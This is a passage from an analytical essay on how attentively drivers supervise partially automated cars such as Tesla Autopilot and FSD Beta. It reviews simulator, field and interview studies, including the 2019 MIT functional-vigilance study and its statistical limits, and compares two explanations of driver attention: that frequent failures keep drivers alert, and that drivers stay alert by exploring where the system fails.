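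*80 MPH and out-of-the-loop* (Biondi, Lohani and colleagues, 2018) compared Autopilot with ordinary driving on a real highway. Twenty-two people, aged 21 to 35 and new to Level 2 systems, drove a Tesla Model S along 63 miles of Interstate 80 in Utah and back, using Autopilot in one direction and driving by hand in the other. For one of the study's two measures, a small motor on the driver's arm vibrated every five minutes, and the driver had to press a switch in response.

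Drivers took 1.07 seconds on average to respond with Autopilot on and 0.88 seconds without it. At 80 miles per hour, a car travels about 7 metres in the extra time. With Autopilot on, their hearts also beat more slowly, at 72 beats per minute rather than 75, and the intervals between beats varied more, which Biondi and colleagues interpreted as signs of lower arousal. Some drivers yawned or struggled to keep their eyes open. But they did not report significantly more mind-wandering with Autopilot on. The researchers suspect that drivers with too little to do become worse at judging their own state, in which case they can't be expected to notice when they need to refocus.

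These are modest effects from a small sample. Because of recording problems, the analysis of response times included only 18 people and the analysis of heart rate only 12. Although drivers were slower in one condition, they responded to more than 99.9 per cent of the vibrations in both. A vibration on the arm is also much easier to notice than a car drifting towards the wrong side of a lane marking.

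None of the three experiments compared a better system with a worse one. Victor and colleagues measured how many drivers missed a single failure of a very reliable system, Greenlee and colleagues tracked how well drivers detected hazards over time, and Biondi and colleagues compared automation with no automation. The experiments give good reason to doubt that people supervise automation well, but they don't show how much worse people supervise it when failures become rarer.

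### Automatic braking that misses hazards

Ernestine Fu, then at Stanford, and her colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They studied automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the car detects an imminent collision. Because sensor data is uncertain, engineers must choose how much evidence of danger should trigger the brakes. A system that requires stronger evidence, which Fu and colleagues call less sensitive, raises fewer false alarms but misses more real hazards.

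In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people drove through a simulated suburb. The braking system missed hazards for some drivers, gave false alarms for others, and worked perfectly for the rest. The researchers also varied how much of the driving the car did. They then compared how well drivers coped with a potentially fatal failure. The researchers describe the car as Level 3, but participants had to monitor the system for failures. SAE International's definitions assign that task to drivers at Level 2, so the results bear on partial automation.

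Drivers were more vigilant with the less sensitive systems and handled the potentially fatal failure better. An earlier simulator experiment by the same group had a similar result. Participants used the system nine times before the car failed to detect a pedestrian who appeared in the road. Those who had learned to expect misses avoided the pedestrian better than those whose system had worked perfectly or given false alarms.

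This supports the imperfection hypothesis and fills the gap that the test-track experiments left. Like Victor's drivers, a driver whose system has braked correctly every time has never been wrong about what the car will do. A driver whose system has missed several hazards has had to brake for them and has no reason to assume that the car will brake for the next one.

The false alarms were also frequent and visible, so if any sign of imperfection kept drivers attentive, the oversensitive system should have helped as well. The usual explanation is that drivers respond differently to the two kinds of error. After repeated misses, they rely less on the system's silence and look for hazards themselves. After repeated false alarms, they take its warnings less seriously but still take its silence to mean that the road is clear. A car that often brakes for shadows may therefore annoy its driver without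 preparing them for a pedestrian it fails to detect. Foroughi and colleagues found that people notice false alarms far more readily than misses, which makes this worse because drivers would most readily notice the errors that do least to prepare them.

Fu and colleagues also found that drivers responded significantly worse when the car did more of the driving, whichever kind of error the braking system made. A designer who wants an attentive driver could therefore leave more of the driving to the person and keep the braking as reliable as possible, which would avoid the extra failures of an insensitive system.

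The experiment's main comparison excludes those extra failures, because every driver faced the same critical failure, whichever system they had been using. The result is therefore about the miss probability m, not total risk. Outside a simulator, drivers using the less sensitive system would face such failures more often.

Suppose a sensitive system misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and its drivers fail to correct half of those misses, so that there is one crash for every 2,000 hazards. If a less sensitive system misses 1 hazard in 10, its drivers must correct 199 of every 200 misses to match that rate. This experiment was too small to show that they would. If the 48 participants were divided equally between the three kinds of system, 16 people used the one that missed hazards. Even if none of them had crashed, the true share of drivers who crash could have been as high as 17 per cent (the upper limit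 at 95 per cent confidence). In the example, that would mean 34 times as many crashes as with the sensitive system.

The case for the insensitive system is stronger if its misses are mostly harmless. In the earlier experiment, the errors before the pedestrian appeared were not life-threatening, so drivers learned from minor failures and applied the lesson to a dangerous one. In related experiments in Fu's 2019 dissertation, *Human operator-autonomous vehicle interactions with system bias and transitions of control*, the car handed control back to the driver after a failure. The severity of a first failure did not seem to affect how well people handled a later one. If drivers learn as much from mild failures as from severe ones, they could learn at little risk. But an ordinary braking system's misses can't be limited to hazards that would do no harm.

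### How often the staged failures happen

The failure rate, the other half of the calculation, is easier to study with data from real driving. In *Exploring implications of the deceleration authority of Adaptive Cruise Control*, Ervin, Bogard and Fancher used data from a field test of cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. They calculated how often drivers would have to brake themselves, depending on how hard the system could brake. With strong braking, the system could handle most ordinary conflicts, and drivers would very rarely need to step in. The researchers expected this to affect vigilance, since people are less ready to do something they hardly ever have to do. But they did not test how rare interventions affect drivers, which Fu and colleagues had studied.

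Recent experiments have not necessarily closed this gap, even when they stage silent failures. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), each participant faced six silent failures in a driving simulator, three with a visible hazard and three with a hidden one. The researchers varied what the car displayed to the driver, not how often it failed. Each scenario lasted about five minutes if the driver did not take over, and afterward participants answered questions about their trust in the car and their awareness of the situation. One failure in five minutes is the rate at which the better software failed in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, and at 60 miles per hour it is one failure every 5 miles. Drivers who face failures that often, and answer questions each time, are likely to be far more alert than drivers whose car last made a serious mistake a year ago.

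Simulators may also misstate how long people take to react. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers, including those in which the car asks the driver to take control. Drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to react in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported from real cars, compared with 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the research literature. This doesn't show that ordinary drivers react faster on the road, because people who test cars for manufacturers are probably trained and expect trouble.

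Averages are a poor guide to m. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers needing far longer than the average, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. An average driver in these studies could have taken over well within the 5.9 seconds available at Mountain View if the car had issued a takeover request. Crashes come from the slow end of the distribution, which takes many more than 48 people to measure.

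## The MIT study of Tesla Autopilot drivers, 2019

Slow reactions are rare, so measuring them takes thousands of cases, preferably from real driving. Lex Fridman and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gathered such cases from 21 Teslas in everyday use. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they examined 18,928 disengagements, when the driver or the car switched Autopilot off. Of these, 8,729 involved a tricky situation, meaning a challenging scene that could have led to harm, and the researchers judged that the driver was vigilant in every one.

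Business Insider reported that the researchers found this surprising because earlier research on how people monitor automation had predicted a worse result. The drivers used Autopilot for 34.8 per cent of their miles, so the result was not due to their avoiding it. The researchers suggested that drivers stayed alert because they knew Autopilot was imperfect and had used it in situations it was not designed for. But these explanations are needed only if the drivers were as attentive as the count suggests.

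### How the researchers judged attention

The cars came from a larger project. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes its methods. Three or four cameras in each car filmed the driver's face and body and the road ahead. A recorder in the boot stored the video with the car's location, its movements and the messages between its electronic systems, so researchers could match what the driver did to what Autopilot was doing. By 2017, the project had 122 drivers and 29 cars, 23 of them Teslas. Some drivers had the equipment installed in their own cars and took part for over a year, while others borrowed a car from MIT for about a month. An industry consortium paid for the project, and its full members had access to the data.

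Annotators reviewed each Autopilot disengagement and decided whether the scene was tricky. If it was, they judged when the driver responded relative to the critical signal, the event that called for action. Several people annotated each tricky situation until they agreed. According to Business Insider, they counted a response as late if it took more than one second.

According to Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary posted on the technology site Slashdot, the cars covered 323,384 miles. In 90.6 per cent of the tricky situations, the driver anticipated the problem and acted before it developed. In another 4.5 per cent, the driver reacted promptly. The remaining 4.9 per cent were classed as "other", which Rei doesn't explain. No driver responded slowly or missed a hazard.

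Rei counts 8,682 tricky situations, while the paper's abstract gives 8,729. Neither explains the difference, which is about half a per cent and too small to change the percentages much. The 47 missing cases are unlikely to be late responses, because the researchers classed the driver as vigilant in all 8,729.

The researchers measured what they called functional vigilance. Their definition, as quoted in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, covers the ability to detect critical signals and the ability to choose when and where to drive and when to supervise. This is broader than what laboratory researchers usually measure. Mackworth's observers had to keep watching the clock until the session ended, but a Tesla driver can switch Autopilot off before a difficult junction, which counts as vigilance under the MIT definition even though the driver never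 finds out how Autopilot would have performed there.

The MIT result is therefore compatible with the vigilance decrement. A driver can be bad at watching for rare failures but still stay safe by predicting where they will happen and driving those stretches by hand. This strategy would not help with a failure the driver has no reason to predict, such as Autopilot's failure to detect the trailer at Williston.

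### What no late responses in 8,729 cases can prove

A count of zero doesn't mean that the true probability is zero. If each case independently has a probability p of a late response, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)^n

This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, which statisticians use as the upper limit for p at 95 per cent confidence. With 8,729 tricky situations, the limit is about 1 late response in 2,900.

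Drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, which is 34.8 per cent of 323,384 miles. If the researchers annotated every disengagement in those miles, drivers met a tricky situation about every 13 miles, and the upper limit is one late response in 37,500 miles. If they annotated only some of the disengagements, the cases came from fewer miles and the limit is higher. With half the miles, for instance, it would be one in about 19,000.

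Crashes are much rarer than that. According to an InsideEVs report on the third quarter of 2024, Tesla compares its own figures with a US rate of one crash per 670,000 miles, which it takes from federal data. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* gives a figure of about 652,000 miles for 2021. So even if late responses were about 18 times as frequent as crashes are nationwide, a study of this size would still have had a 1 in 20 chance of recording none.

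Many late responses do no harm. But if late responses were as frequent as the upper limit allows and 1 in 18 ended in a crash, Autopilot drivers would crash from this cause alone as often as the average American driver crashes from all causes. To show that late responses are rarer than crashes, researchers would need about 2 million Autopilot miles without a late response, 18 times as many as this study had.

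The study also recorded no crashes, which is even weaker evidence. At the US rate, ordinary drivers would have 0.17 crashes on average over 112,500 miles, and an 85 per cent chance of having none. InsideEVs reports that Tesla's rate for Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025 was one crash per 6.36 million miles, which would produce an average of about 0.02 crashes over the same distance. Zero crashes is consistent with both rates, although one is more than nine times the other. Comparing the two rates is not a fair test of Autopilot anyway, because drivers seem to use it mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent than on residential streets, as Business Insider points out.

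The calculation also wrongly assumes that the 8,729 cases are independent. They came from 21 cars, an average of 416 per car, and a careful driver is probably careful most of the time. If each car had one main driver and none of the 21 was prone to late responses, the upper limit on the share of similar drivers who are prone to them is 13 per cent. Lowering this limit would require more drivers, not just more miles from the same 21 cars. The limit for drivers matters more than the one for situations if a small minority of drivers causes most of the crashes, which seems plausible.

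Another problem is that few of the cases tested a driver's reactions. In 90.6 per cent of them, the driver anticipated the danger and acted before it developed, so nobody knows how often Autopilot would have failed if it had been left on. Some of those takeovers prevented a crash, and others were probably unnecessary. The cases most like catching a failure already under way are the 4.5 per cent, about 390, in which the driver reacted promptly. With no late responses among 390, the upper limit on the rate of late responses is about 1 in 130.

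These 390 reactions were also remarkably fast if none took longer than a second. A separate MIT study found that people need about 390 to 600 milliseconds to detect and react to a road hazard after a single glance, so reactions that fast are possible. But the manufacturers' drivers in Liang and colleagues' review averaged 1.14 seconds, so it would be surprising if ordinary owners reacted within a second all 390 times. The owners may have been ready because they had been watching the hazard develop before they had to act. The annotators may also have started timing later than another researcher would have, because deciding when a slowing car ahead becomes a critical signal is a matter of judgement.

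A few errors of judgement could change the result. About 425 cases were in the "other" category. If four of them were really late responses, the observed rate would be 1 in about 2,200, above the supposed upper limit of 1 in 2,900. The researchers acknowledged that their ratings were subjective. Having several people agree on each case guards against one person's carelessness but does not show that a second group would have reached the same verdicts.

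Despite these weaknesses, the study matters for the break-even argument, which favours a less reliable system only if its drivers catch almost every failure. The MIT drivers may have done so. If the limit of 1 in 2,900 applied to failures, early Autopilot could in principle be safer than a system that fails up to 2,900 times less often. With the limit of 1 in 130, that possibility is guaranteed only for systems up to 130 times as reliable. In both cases, early Autopilot would be safer only if drivers of the better system became far less attentive, which the study did not measure.

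### Hazards that left no disengagement

The researchers looked for tricky situations only around disengagements. This would catch most late responses, since a driver who brakes late still takes over. But a driver who never notices the hazard doesn't take over, so the case enters the data only if Autopilot switches itself off or the car crashes. If Autopilot handles the hazard, or the car drifts over a line with no vehicle alongside and then recovers, there is no disengagement to annotate.

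The finding that drivers missed no hazards follows largely from how the researchers selected the cases. Suppose a driver meets 10,000 hazards with Autopilot on and is looking at a phone during 1,000 of them. If Autopilot handles 99 per cent of those 1,000 by itself, the data omit 990 and include the 10 that end in a late response or a crash. If the driver takes over in all of the other 9,000, the data contain 9,010 cases, of which about 0.1 per cent are late responses or crashes, even though the driver was inattentive in 10 per cent of the hazards.

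Autopilot dealt with the 990 hazards, so they were not failures in the sense used here, and they did no harm. But the driver didn't know which hazards Autopilot would handle. Someone who looks away during a tenth of them is relying on luck, and harm may come only after far more miles than the study covered.

The driver who died at Mountain View shows how this could happen. He would have looked reasonably attentive if judged only by the two earlier swerves he corrected. The evidence of his inattention came from the record of the game on his phone, which covered miles where nothing went wrong. An analysis of disengagements leaves out that kind of driving.

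According to Business Insider, the researchers acknowledged this limitation. It is the most serious objection to the study because it would apply even with a perfect sample and no annotation mistakes. The project had the recordings to address it. Fridman and colleagues had criticised earlier studies of everyday driving for concentrating on crashes and near-crashes and leaving the vast majority of the data unanalysed. They wanted to examine whole trips, including long stretches in which the car drives itself and nothing happens.

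With that video, annotators could have picked random stretches of Autopilot driving and marked every hazard on the road without knowing whether the driver took over. A second group could then have checked whether the driver was looking. This would have counted the hazards drivers missed as well as those they corrected. Later studies from the same programme examined where drivers looked during Autopilot use.

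### Niedermeyer's criticism and the researchers' caveats

The paper had caused considerable controversy within weeks of its release, according to *Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study*, an Autonocast podcast episode about its problems. Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist and one of the podcast's hosts, wrote the most detailed criticism, published in The Drive. He complained in part that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had quoted the paper on Twitter as evidence of Autopilot's safety without mentioning its caveats. Niedermeyer did not blame the researchers for that, who had stressed that their findings did not extend to all Autopilot users or to other systems.

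Niedermeyer's main objection to the study itself was about who took part. The project recruited owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. He argued that this attracted Tesla enthusiasts, many of them shareholders, who were likely to put on a show of safe driving for a study they expected to vindicate Autopilot. The researchers conceded that their sample was small, that Tesla owners tend to be comfortable with technology, and that the sample lacked high-risk groups such as teenagers. None of these caveats covers the possibility that participants wanted Autopilot to do well, which Niedermeyer says the researchers appear not to have considered.

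He gives no evidence that any participant acted for the cameras, and doing so for a year or more would be hard. A commenter under Rei's summary claimed to be one of the drivers and to have answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre, with the cameras installed in September 2016. They wrote that they remembered the cameras and paid extra attention perhaps 1 per cent of the time. Nobody has verified this account, and people may not know how much being filmed affects them. The cars also had labels on their windows announcing the recording.

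The project's rules for cleaning its data are a less obvious source of bias. Participants could ask the researchers to remove particular trips, dates or times. This is a reasonable protection for people being filmed for months, and there is no sign that anyone used it to hide a frightening moment. But the study found no late responses, so removing a trip that contained even one would have changed the headline result. The researchers also removed trips by anyone who had not formally agreed to take part, which would exclude a friend or relative who borrowed the car and knew less about Autopilot than its owner.

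One of Niedermeyer's objections probably doesn't apply to the Tesla result. He pointed out that people who drove MIT's own cars had to pass a criminal background check and a driving-record review, and that MIT then trained them more thoroughly than a dealer would. That is true, and the training included at least 30 minutes on a highway. However, the list of features covered in the training includes Volvo's Pilot Assist and Cadillac's Super Cruise but not Autopilot. This suggests that the Tesla drivers were using their own cars and did not go through the screening or the training.

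Niedermeyer also questioned Fridman's motives. He cited the project's stated aim of making automated driving "safe and enjoyable", and wrote that Fridman had blocked a research director at the chip maker Nvidia on Twitter for suggesting peer review. He admitted that Fridman had blocked him too, which had affected his view of the work. None of this is direct evidence about whether drivers reacted in time. The lack of peer review is a fairer complaint. The paper came out on an MIT website, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have followed. Reviewers could have asked how often the annotators disagreed at first, what the "other" cases were, and why the rule for a late response was one second.

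He was also surprised that the researchers had not tested the NTSB's conclusions about the Williston crash. The NTSB had found that the lack of firm restrictions on where Autopilot would operate contributed to Brown's death, whereas the researchers thought that using Autopilot beyond its intended conditions might help drivers learn its limits. Both could be right if using it this way teaches most drivers something but occasionally leads to a fatal crash. A study of 21 cars cannot show which effect is larger, because it would very probably include no deaths either way.

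Niedermeyer expected functional vigilance to decline over a longer period, as drivers grew used to Autopilot and Tesla improved it through software updates. The researchers had conceded that safety problems might appear after longer use than they had studied. Niedermeyer quotes Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, who become complacent and think they know more about Autopilot than they do. In Bailey and Scerbo's experiments, too, monitoring worsened as people gained experience with a system. A single percentage for the whole study can't show such a trend, but researchers could look for one by comparing recordings from each driver's first months with later ones.

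Changes in the car itself are harder to study with these data. According to Rei, fewer than a quarter of the cars had Hardware 2, Tesla's second generation of Autopilot equipment, and most of the miles were driven on older software. Tesla was about to introduce a third generation when the paper appeared. The participants were therefore supervising a system in which tricky situations arose about every 13 miles. Rei concluded from the researchers' explanation that drivers might get worse as the cars improved, but the study didn't include those improved cars. At most five of the 21 cars had Hardware 2, too few to show whether their drivers watched the road any less.

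## Imperfection or exploration: two explanations and how to tell them apart

Whether drivers would watch a more reliable Autopilot less closely depends on why drivers in the MIT study watched theirs. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* discusses two possible reasons, which Rei summarises. The imperfection hypothesis is that tricky situations were common enough to keep drivers from trusting the system too much. The exploration hypothesis is that drivers had learned the system's limits by using it, including where it was not meant to work.

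The two hypotheses have different consequences for a carmaker, though they are easy to confuse because a driver can only discover a limit in a car that has one. If frequent failures keep drivers attentive, every improvement to the software makes them somewhat less attentive. If exploring the system's limits keeps them attentive, the software can improve without that effect, as long as drivers know where the remaining failures are.

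### How each mechanism would work

The imperfection hypothesis starts with a mistake that the driver notices. The driver then expects another, looks further ahead, and takes over early when it comes. To see how long this effect would last, let E be the number of failures a driver expects on a trip and F the number they noticed on the latest trip. A simple learning rule is

new E = E + a × (F − E)

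where a is the weight the driver gives to the latest trip. With a = 0.1, E moves a tenth of the way towards the latest result each time. If failures continue at a steady rate, E settles near that rate. If they stop, E halves about every seven trips, and attention falls with it.

In *Designer Driving*, Kazi and colleagues examined the link between failures and trust in a ten-day simulator study with 15 people. The participants used adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. The system was 100, 50 or 0 per cent reliable, depending on the group. Reliability influenced trust, and trust in the fully reliable system rose over time. But there was evidence that drivers' trust did not match the reliability they had experienced. If drivers' expectations depend only weakly on failures, a modest improvement in the software may not change their attention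 much.

Drivers who expect failures don't necessarily watch more closely, either. Kari Koskinen and colleagues, writing for LSE Business Review, analysed how Tesla owners on an online forum discussed Autopilot's unpleasant surprises. Some had learned how it behaved and felt in control. Others stayed wary and kept using it, under some stress. A third group stopped using it in certain situations or altogether. The wary drivers fit the imperfection hypothesis, while the confident ones sound more like explorers. A study of people using Autopilot would leave out the drivers who gave it up, and so miss one common reaction to failures.

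Under the exploration hypothesis, a driver tries the system in many places, learns where it fails, and takes over before reaching those places again. The driver pays close attention on the first few tries, when unsure what the car will do, and less attention after learning how it behaves. The commenter under Rei's summary who claimed to have been in the MIT study described something like this. They said they had learned that Autopilot handled hill crests badly, which caused many of their disengagements.

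If the car fails at a certain place on a share q of passes, the chance that n tries will reveal the failure is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Exploration is a good way to find frequent failures but not rare ones. Five tries have a 97 per cent chance of revealing a failure that happens half the time, but only a 10 per cent chance for one that happens once in 50 passes.

Specific knowledge of this kind may matter more than general trust. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) studied how 26 people responded when the system failed. Users' mental models, meaning their ideas of how the system works and what it can't do, influenced their reactions. The study found no effect of trust, but with so few people it could easily have missed one.

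### Where the predictions differ

The two mechanisms predict different behaviour when the failure rate, the software or the road changes.

| Situation | Imperfection hypothesis | Exploration hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Failures continue at the same rate for months | Attention stays high | Attention fades, except near known weak spots |
| An update makes failures rarer | Attention falls as trouble-free miles add up | Attention rises while the driver tests the new version, then fades |
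| After months without a failure, the driver takes a new road | Attention stays low | Attention rises |
| On a route with frequent failures, the car fails at a place where it has always coped | The driver is ready | The driver is not ready |

An experimenter could learn most by staging a failure at a place where the car has always driven correctly. The imperfection hypothesis predicts that the driver will be watchful even there because of failures elsewhere on the route, while the exploration hypothesis predicts that the driver will have learned only about the places where the car failed. Whether drivers are watchful at a place with no past failures also matters most for safety, since the deadliest failures are likely to be ones the driver has never seen.

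The two hypotheses predict the same thing in many ordinary situations. Both imply that drivers will be attentive in their first weeks with an error-prone car, and inattentive on a familiar road where nothing has gone wrong for months. Both also imply that a scare will restore attention, at least at the place where it happened.

The 2019 study can't separate the two explanations because its drivers had both reasons to be attentive. They met a tricky situation about every 13 miles, and they were using a system with many limits to discover. The published result also combines all drivers, places and months. Drivers usually anticipated the problem, which fits exploration slightly better because anticipating trouble requires some idea of where it will come. But a driver who sees signs for roadworks can anticipate trouble without having learned anything about how Autopilot behaves there.

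The MIT recordings included each car's location, so the researchers might have been able to tell the two explanations apart by checking whether drivers took over earlier at places they had already driven through with Autopilot on. They could also have compared each driver's attention on the same roads in the weeks before and after a software update.

The laboratory results are mixed. People stayed more alert when reliability changed than when it was steadily poor, which is consistent with the exploration hypothesis. In the replication, however, steadily poor reliability also helped people stay alert.

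### One commute, before and after an update

Suppose a driver has used her car's driving system on the same 20-mile commute for six months. Every second morning it steers towards an exit ramp, and one morning in four it wanders at the crest of a hill. It has always braked for the queue that forms before a junction. If she never intervened, the system would fail 0.75 times per commute, or about 173 times in a year of 230 commutes.

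If the imperfection hypothesis is right, she watches the road the whole way, including at the queue. If the exploration hypothesis is right, she takes over before the ramp and the crest but relaxes elsewhere, including at the queue. Recording her eyes as she approaches the queue would show which hypothesis is right.

Now an update fixes the ramp and the crest but introduces a new fault, which makes the car fail to brake for the queue once in 50 mornings. The car now fails fewer than five times a year, 37.5 times less often than before.

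Under the imperfection hypothesis, her attention declines everywhere. With the learning rule above and a = 0.1, the number of failures she expects falls from 0.75 to 0.09 after 20 trouble-free mornings. The queue fault has a 67 per cent chance of not having appeared by then. Even if she then misses every failure, the old software was safer only if she missed fewer than 2.7 per cent of its failures.

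Under the exploration hypothesis, she notices that the car behaves differently and tests it again along the whole route. For a few mornings she watches it at the queue more closely than she did before the update. But she has only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault in five mornings, and would need about 150 mornings for a 95 per cent chance. If the car brakes correctly all week, she decides it can handle queues and stops watching there.

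Exploration could therefore make the update dangerous even if it removes failures, because it also matters where the remaining failures happen. With the old software, she drove the two bad places by hand, so the car had no chance to fail there. With the new software, it fails nearly five times a year at a place where she isn't ready.

She may also keep taking over before the ramp out of habit and never discover that the update fixed the problem. The commenter in the MIT study still watched for exits, where Autopilot "used to be bad" about following the right line. Drivers can remember a limit after it has been fixed, which would slow the loss of attention that the imperfection hypothesis predicts.

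### Careful volunteers and easy miles

The MIT result may have arisen because attentive people chose to take part. If so, the same people would watch just as closely in a near-perfect car, and neither failures nor novelty would explain much of their attention. A fair test has to compare the same driver's attention with two systems, or with one system before and after it changes.

This possibility overlaps with exploration, because Tesla enthusiasts may be unusually keen explorers. In CleanTechnica's *Why Do Tesla Fans Say They Don’t Experience Drowsiness & Distraction On Autopilot?*, Zach Shahan, a Tesla owner who admits he is biased, compares using Autopilot to playing a stimulating video game. He watches for what each update has changed and for known weaknesses, such as Autopilot's failure to avoid potholes, so his account includes both exploration and imperfection. A second writer in the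 same article drove almost 5,000 miles with a Kia system that she found very similar to Autopilot, and reports that it became easy to "zone out". If the two systems really were alike, the difference came from the drivers or the roads. Exploration may keep people who enjoy it attentive but do little for people who just want to get to work.

Drivers may also have used Autopilot mainly where it was easy to supervise. The MIT drivers chose when to use it, which they did for 34.8 per cent of their miles, and they probably avoided some of the hardest ones. Attention would then depend on the road, and any apparent effect of the failure rate would disappear when the same drivers were compared on the same roads. Choosing easy miles makes driving safer, but it is little evidence of how well someone watches once the system is on.

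### What Tesla drivers told interviewers

Interviews with people who used two Tesla systems come closer to a fair comparison. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers between February and June 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each. FSD Beta was a trial version of a Level 2 system that extended Autopilot from highways to city streets. It made far more mistakes than Autopilot, and one driver counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip.

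About 82 per cent of the interviewees had both Autopilot and FSD Beta, and many described using them very differently. Forty-six described complacency with Autopilot, such as reading emails or taking their eyes off the road for long stretches, but the researchers recorded no such accounts for FSD Beta. Twenty-one described driving hands-free with Autopilot, compared with two for FSD Beta. Drivers compared supervising FSD Beta to babysitting. Twenty-five mentioned a higher workload with it, and 31 described being readier to take over.

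The imperfection hypothesis predicts this result, which is hard to attribute to careful volunteers because largely the same people were attentive with one system and careless with the other. The result also shows that enthusiasts aren't always attentive. The researchers recruited these drivers through online Tesla communities, much as MIT recruited some of its participants, yet one driver claimed to have gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up.

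But the two systems differed in more than their failure rates. City streets require more attention than highways, whichever system is in use. FSD Beta was also newer to the drivers, who had used it for 8 months on average, compared with 27 for Autopilot, so they had more left to explore. Tesla had warned them in an email that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", and it collected driving data to confirm that they could stay in the programme. This monitoring gave them a reason to use the system properly and perhaps to avoid admitting misuse. The figures are also counts of people who mentioned a behaviour in an interview, so they don't measure how often it happened.

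Drivers' reasons for switching the systems off give more direct evidence of exploration. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed what the same 103 people said about this. One driver tested every FSD Beta update on the same sections of road. If the car did something really bad a few times on one section, the driver stopped using FSD Beta there until the next update, then tried again. Another would not use it in crowded parts of New York because they had not tested it enough there.

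A third driver saw no point in using FSD Beta on the same roads until the next update, because it would behave the same way. This departs from the exploration hypothesis, because when the novelty wore off, the driver used the system less but did not necessarily pay less attention while using it. If many people behave like this, a study that measures attention only while the system is on could find no decline, because the bored drivers would have switched it off.

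Failures had a similar effect on some people. One driver stopped using the system for about a month after the car suddenly braked from 80 miles per hour to about 40 on an Interstate, in perfect weather and with traffic behind. Another, who had trusted Autopilot too much at first, realised they had to pay attention after hitting some road debris. The imperfection hypothesis describes only the second reaction.

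The interviews also suggest that drivers don't always use these systems where and when supervision is easy. Several people switched off FSD Beta, the less reliable system, when they were tired because they knew it needed close attention. Others relied on Autopilot because they were tired, and one said it was useful after a few too many drinks. Part of any difference in attention between a reliable system and an unreliable one may therefore come from the state drivers are in when they switch it on.

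Later papers from Delft University of Technology draw on the same interviews, so they do not independently confirm these findings. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) asked whether the cars behaved as drivers expected and whether drivers understood and accepted their responsibility. They found that drivers followed safety rules inconsistently, and that how clearly the driver could be held responsible depended partly on whether Autopilot or FSD Beta was on.

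An earlier analysis, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), found seven cases in which drivers felt safe even though the car had not braked as they wanted. One driver felt very safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to override sudden braking. Feeling safe in an imperfect car is therefore not a sign of inattention, and researchers who use ratings of trust or safety to measure attention could mistake attentive drivers for inattentive ones.

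Together, the interviews suggest that both mechanisms operate. Exploration seems to affect where and when people use a system, and the system's failure rate seems to affect how closely they watch once it is on. If so, a carmaker that improves its software should expect drivers to watch less closely, even if they know its limits well.

### What learning by trial costs, and what it misses

A driver who learns a system's limits by trial has to let the car approach them, usually near pedestrians and other motorists who have not agreed to take part. When Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, some owners immediately took their hands off the wheel to see how far the car could drive itself on highways, country lanes and suburban streets. MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) reports that this led to dangerous situations and near accidents, which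 drivers filmed and posted on YouTube.

The practice continued after the first release. In the 2022 interviews, 48 people described using Autopilot on roads or in conditions it was not meant for, some out of curiosity and others because they didn't know its limits. One FSD Beta user recalled that the first time they tried it, the car veered towards another car on their own street. Another said it had "tried to kill us a couple times" during early demonstrations to friends and family.

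Drivers are probably at their most attentive during such tests, but small risks add up when many people take them. About 160,000 drivers had FSD Beta at around the time of the interviews. Suppose that, after an update, each of them tried one difficult junction once, the car failed on one try in ten, and drivers missed one failure in 1,000, crashing each time. There would be 16,000 failures and 16 crashes, and drivers would have learned about only one kind of junction. This scenario and its rates are assumptions, but they show why a test that is reasonably safe for one owner may be a bad way to teach all owners what the system can do.

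Sensible drivers are least willing to test the car's most dangerous limits. One interviewee would not wait to see whether the car could turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, because waiting might lead to an accident. A driver who takes over in this situation stays safe but doesn't find out what the car would have done.

Drivers could instead learn about such limits from the manual, but they may forget them. For *The Evolution of Mental Model, Trust and Acceptance of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2013), Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems had 51 people drive the same 56 kilometres of simulated highway three times within six weeks. One group had first read a realistic description of the system that included all its potential failures. Another had read an idealised description that mentioned none, and a third had read about additional failures that never occurred.

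Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that people's mental models became more alike as they gained experience, even when those models were initially incorrect and incomplete. What people first believed still remained important. The convergence helps when drivers stop expecting a failure that doesn't exist. But a driver who has never experienced a failure they were warned about cannot tell whether the warning was false or the failure is just rare, so they may also discard a true warning.

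Beggiato and colleagues found this on real roads. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, 15 people new to adaptive cruise control drove a test car ten times. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after about the fifth drive. Participants tended to forget limits they had read about in the manual but had not experienced. A driver may therefore stop learning after a few hours, having met the frequent failures and begun to forget the rare ones.

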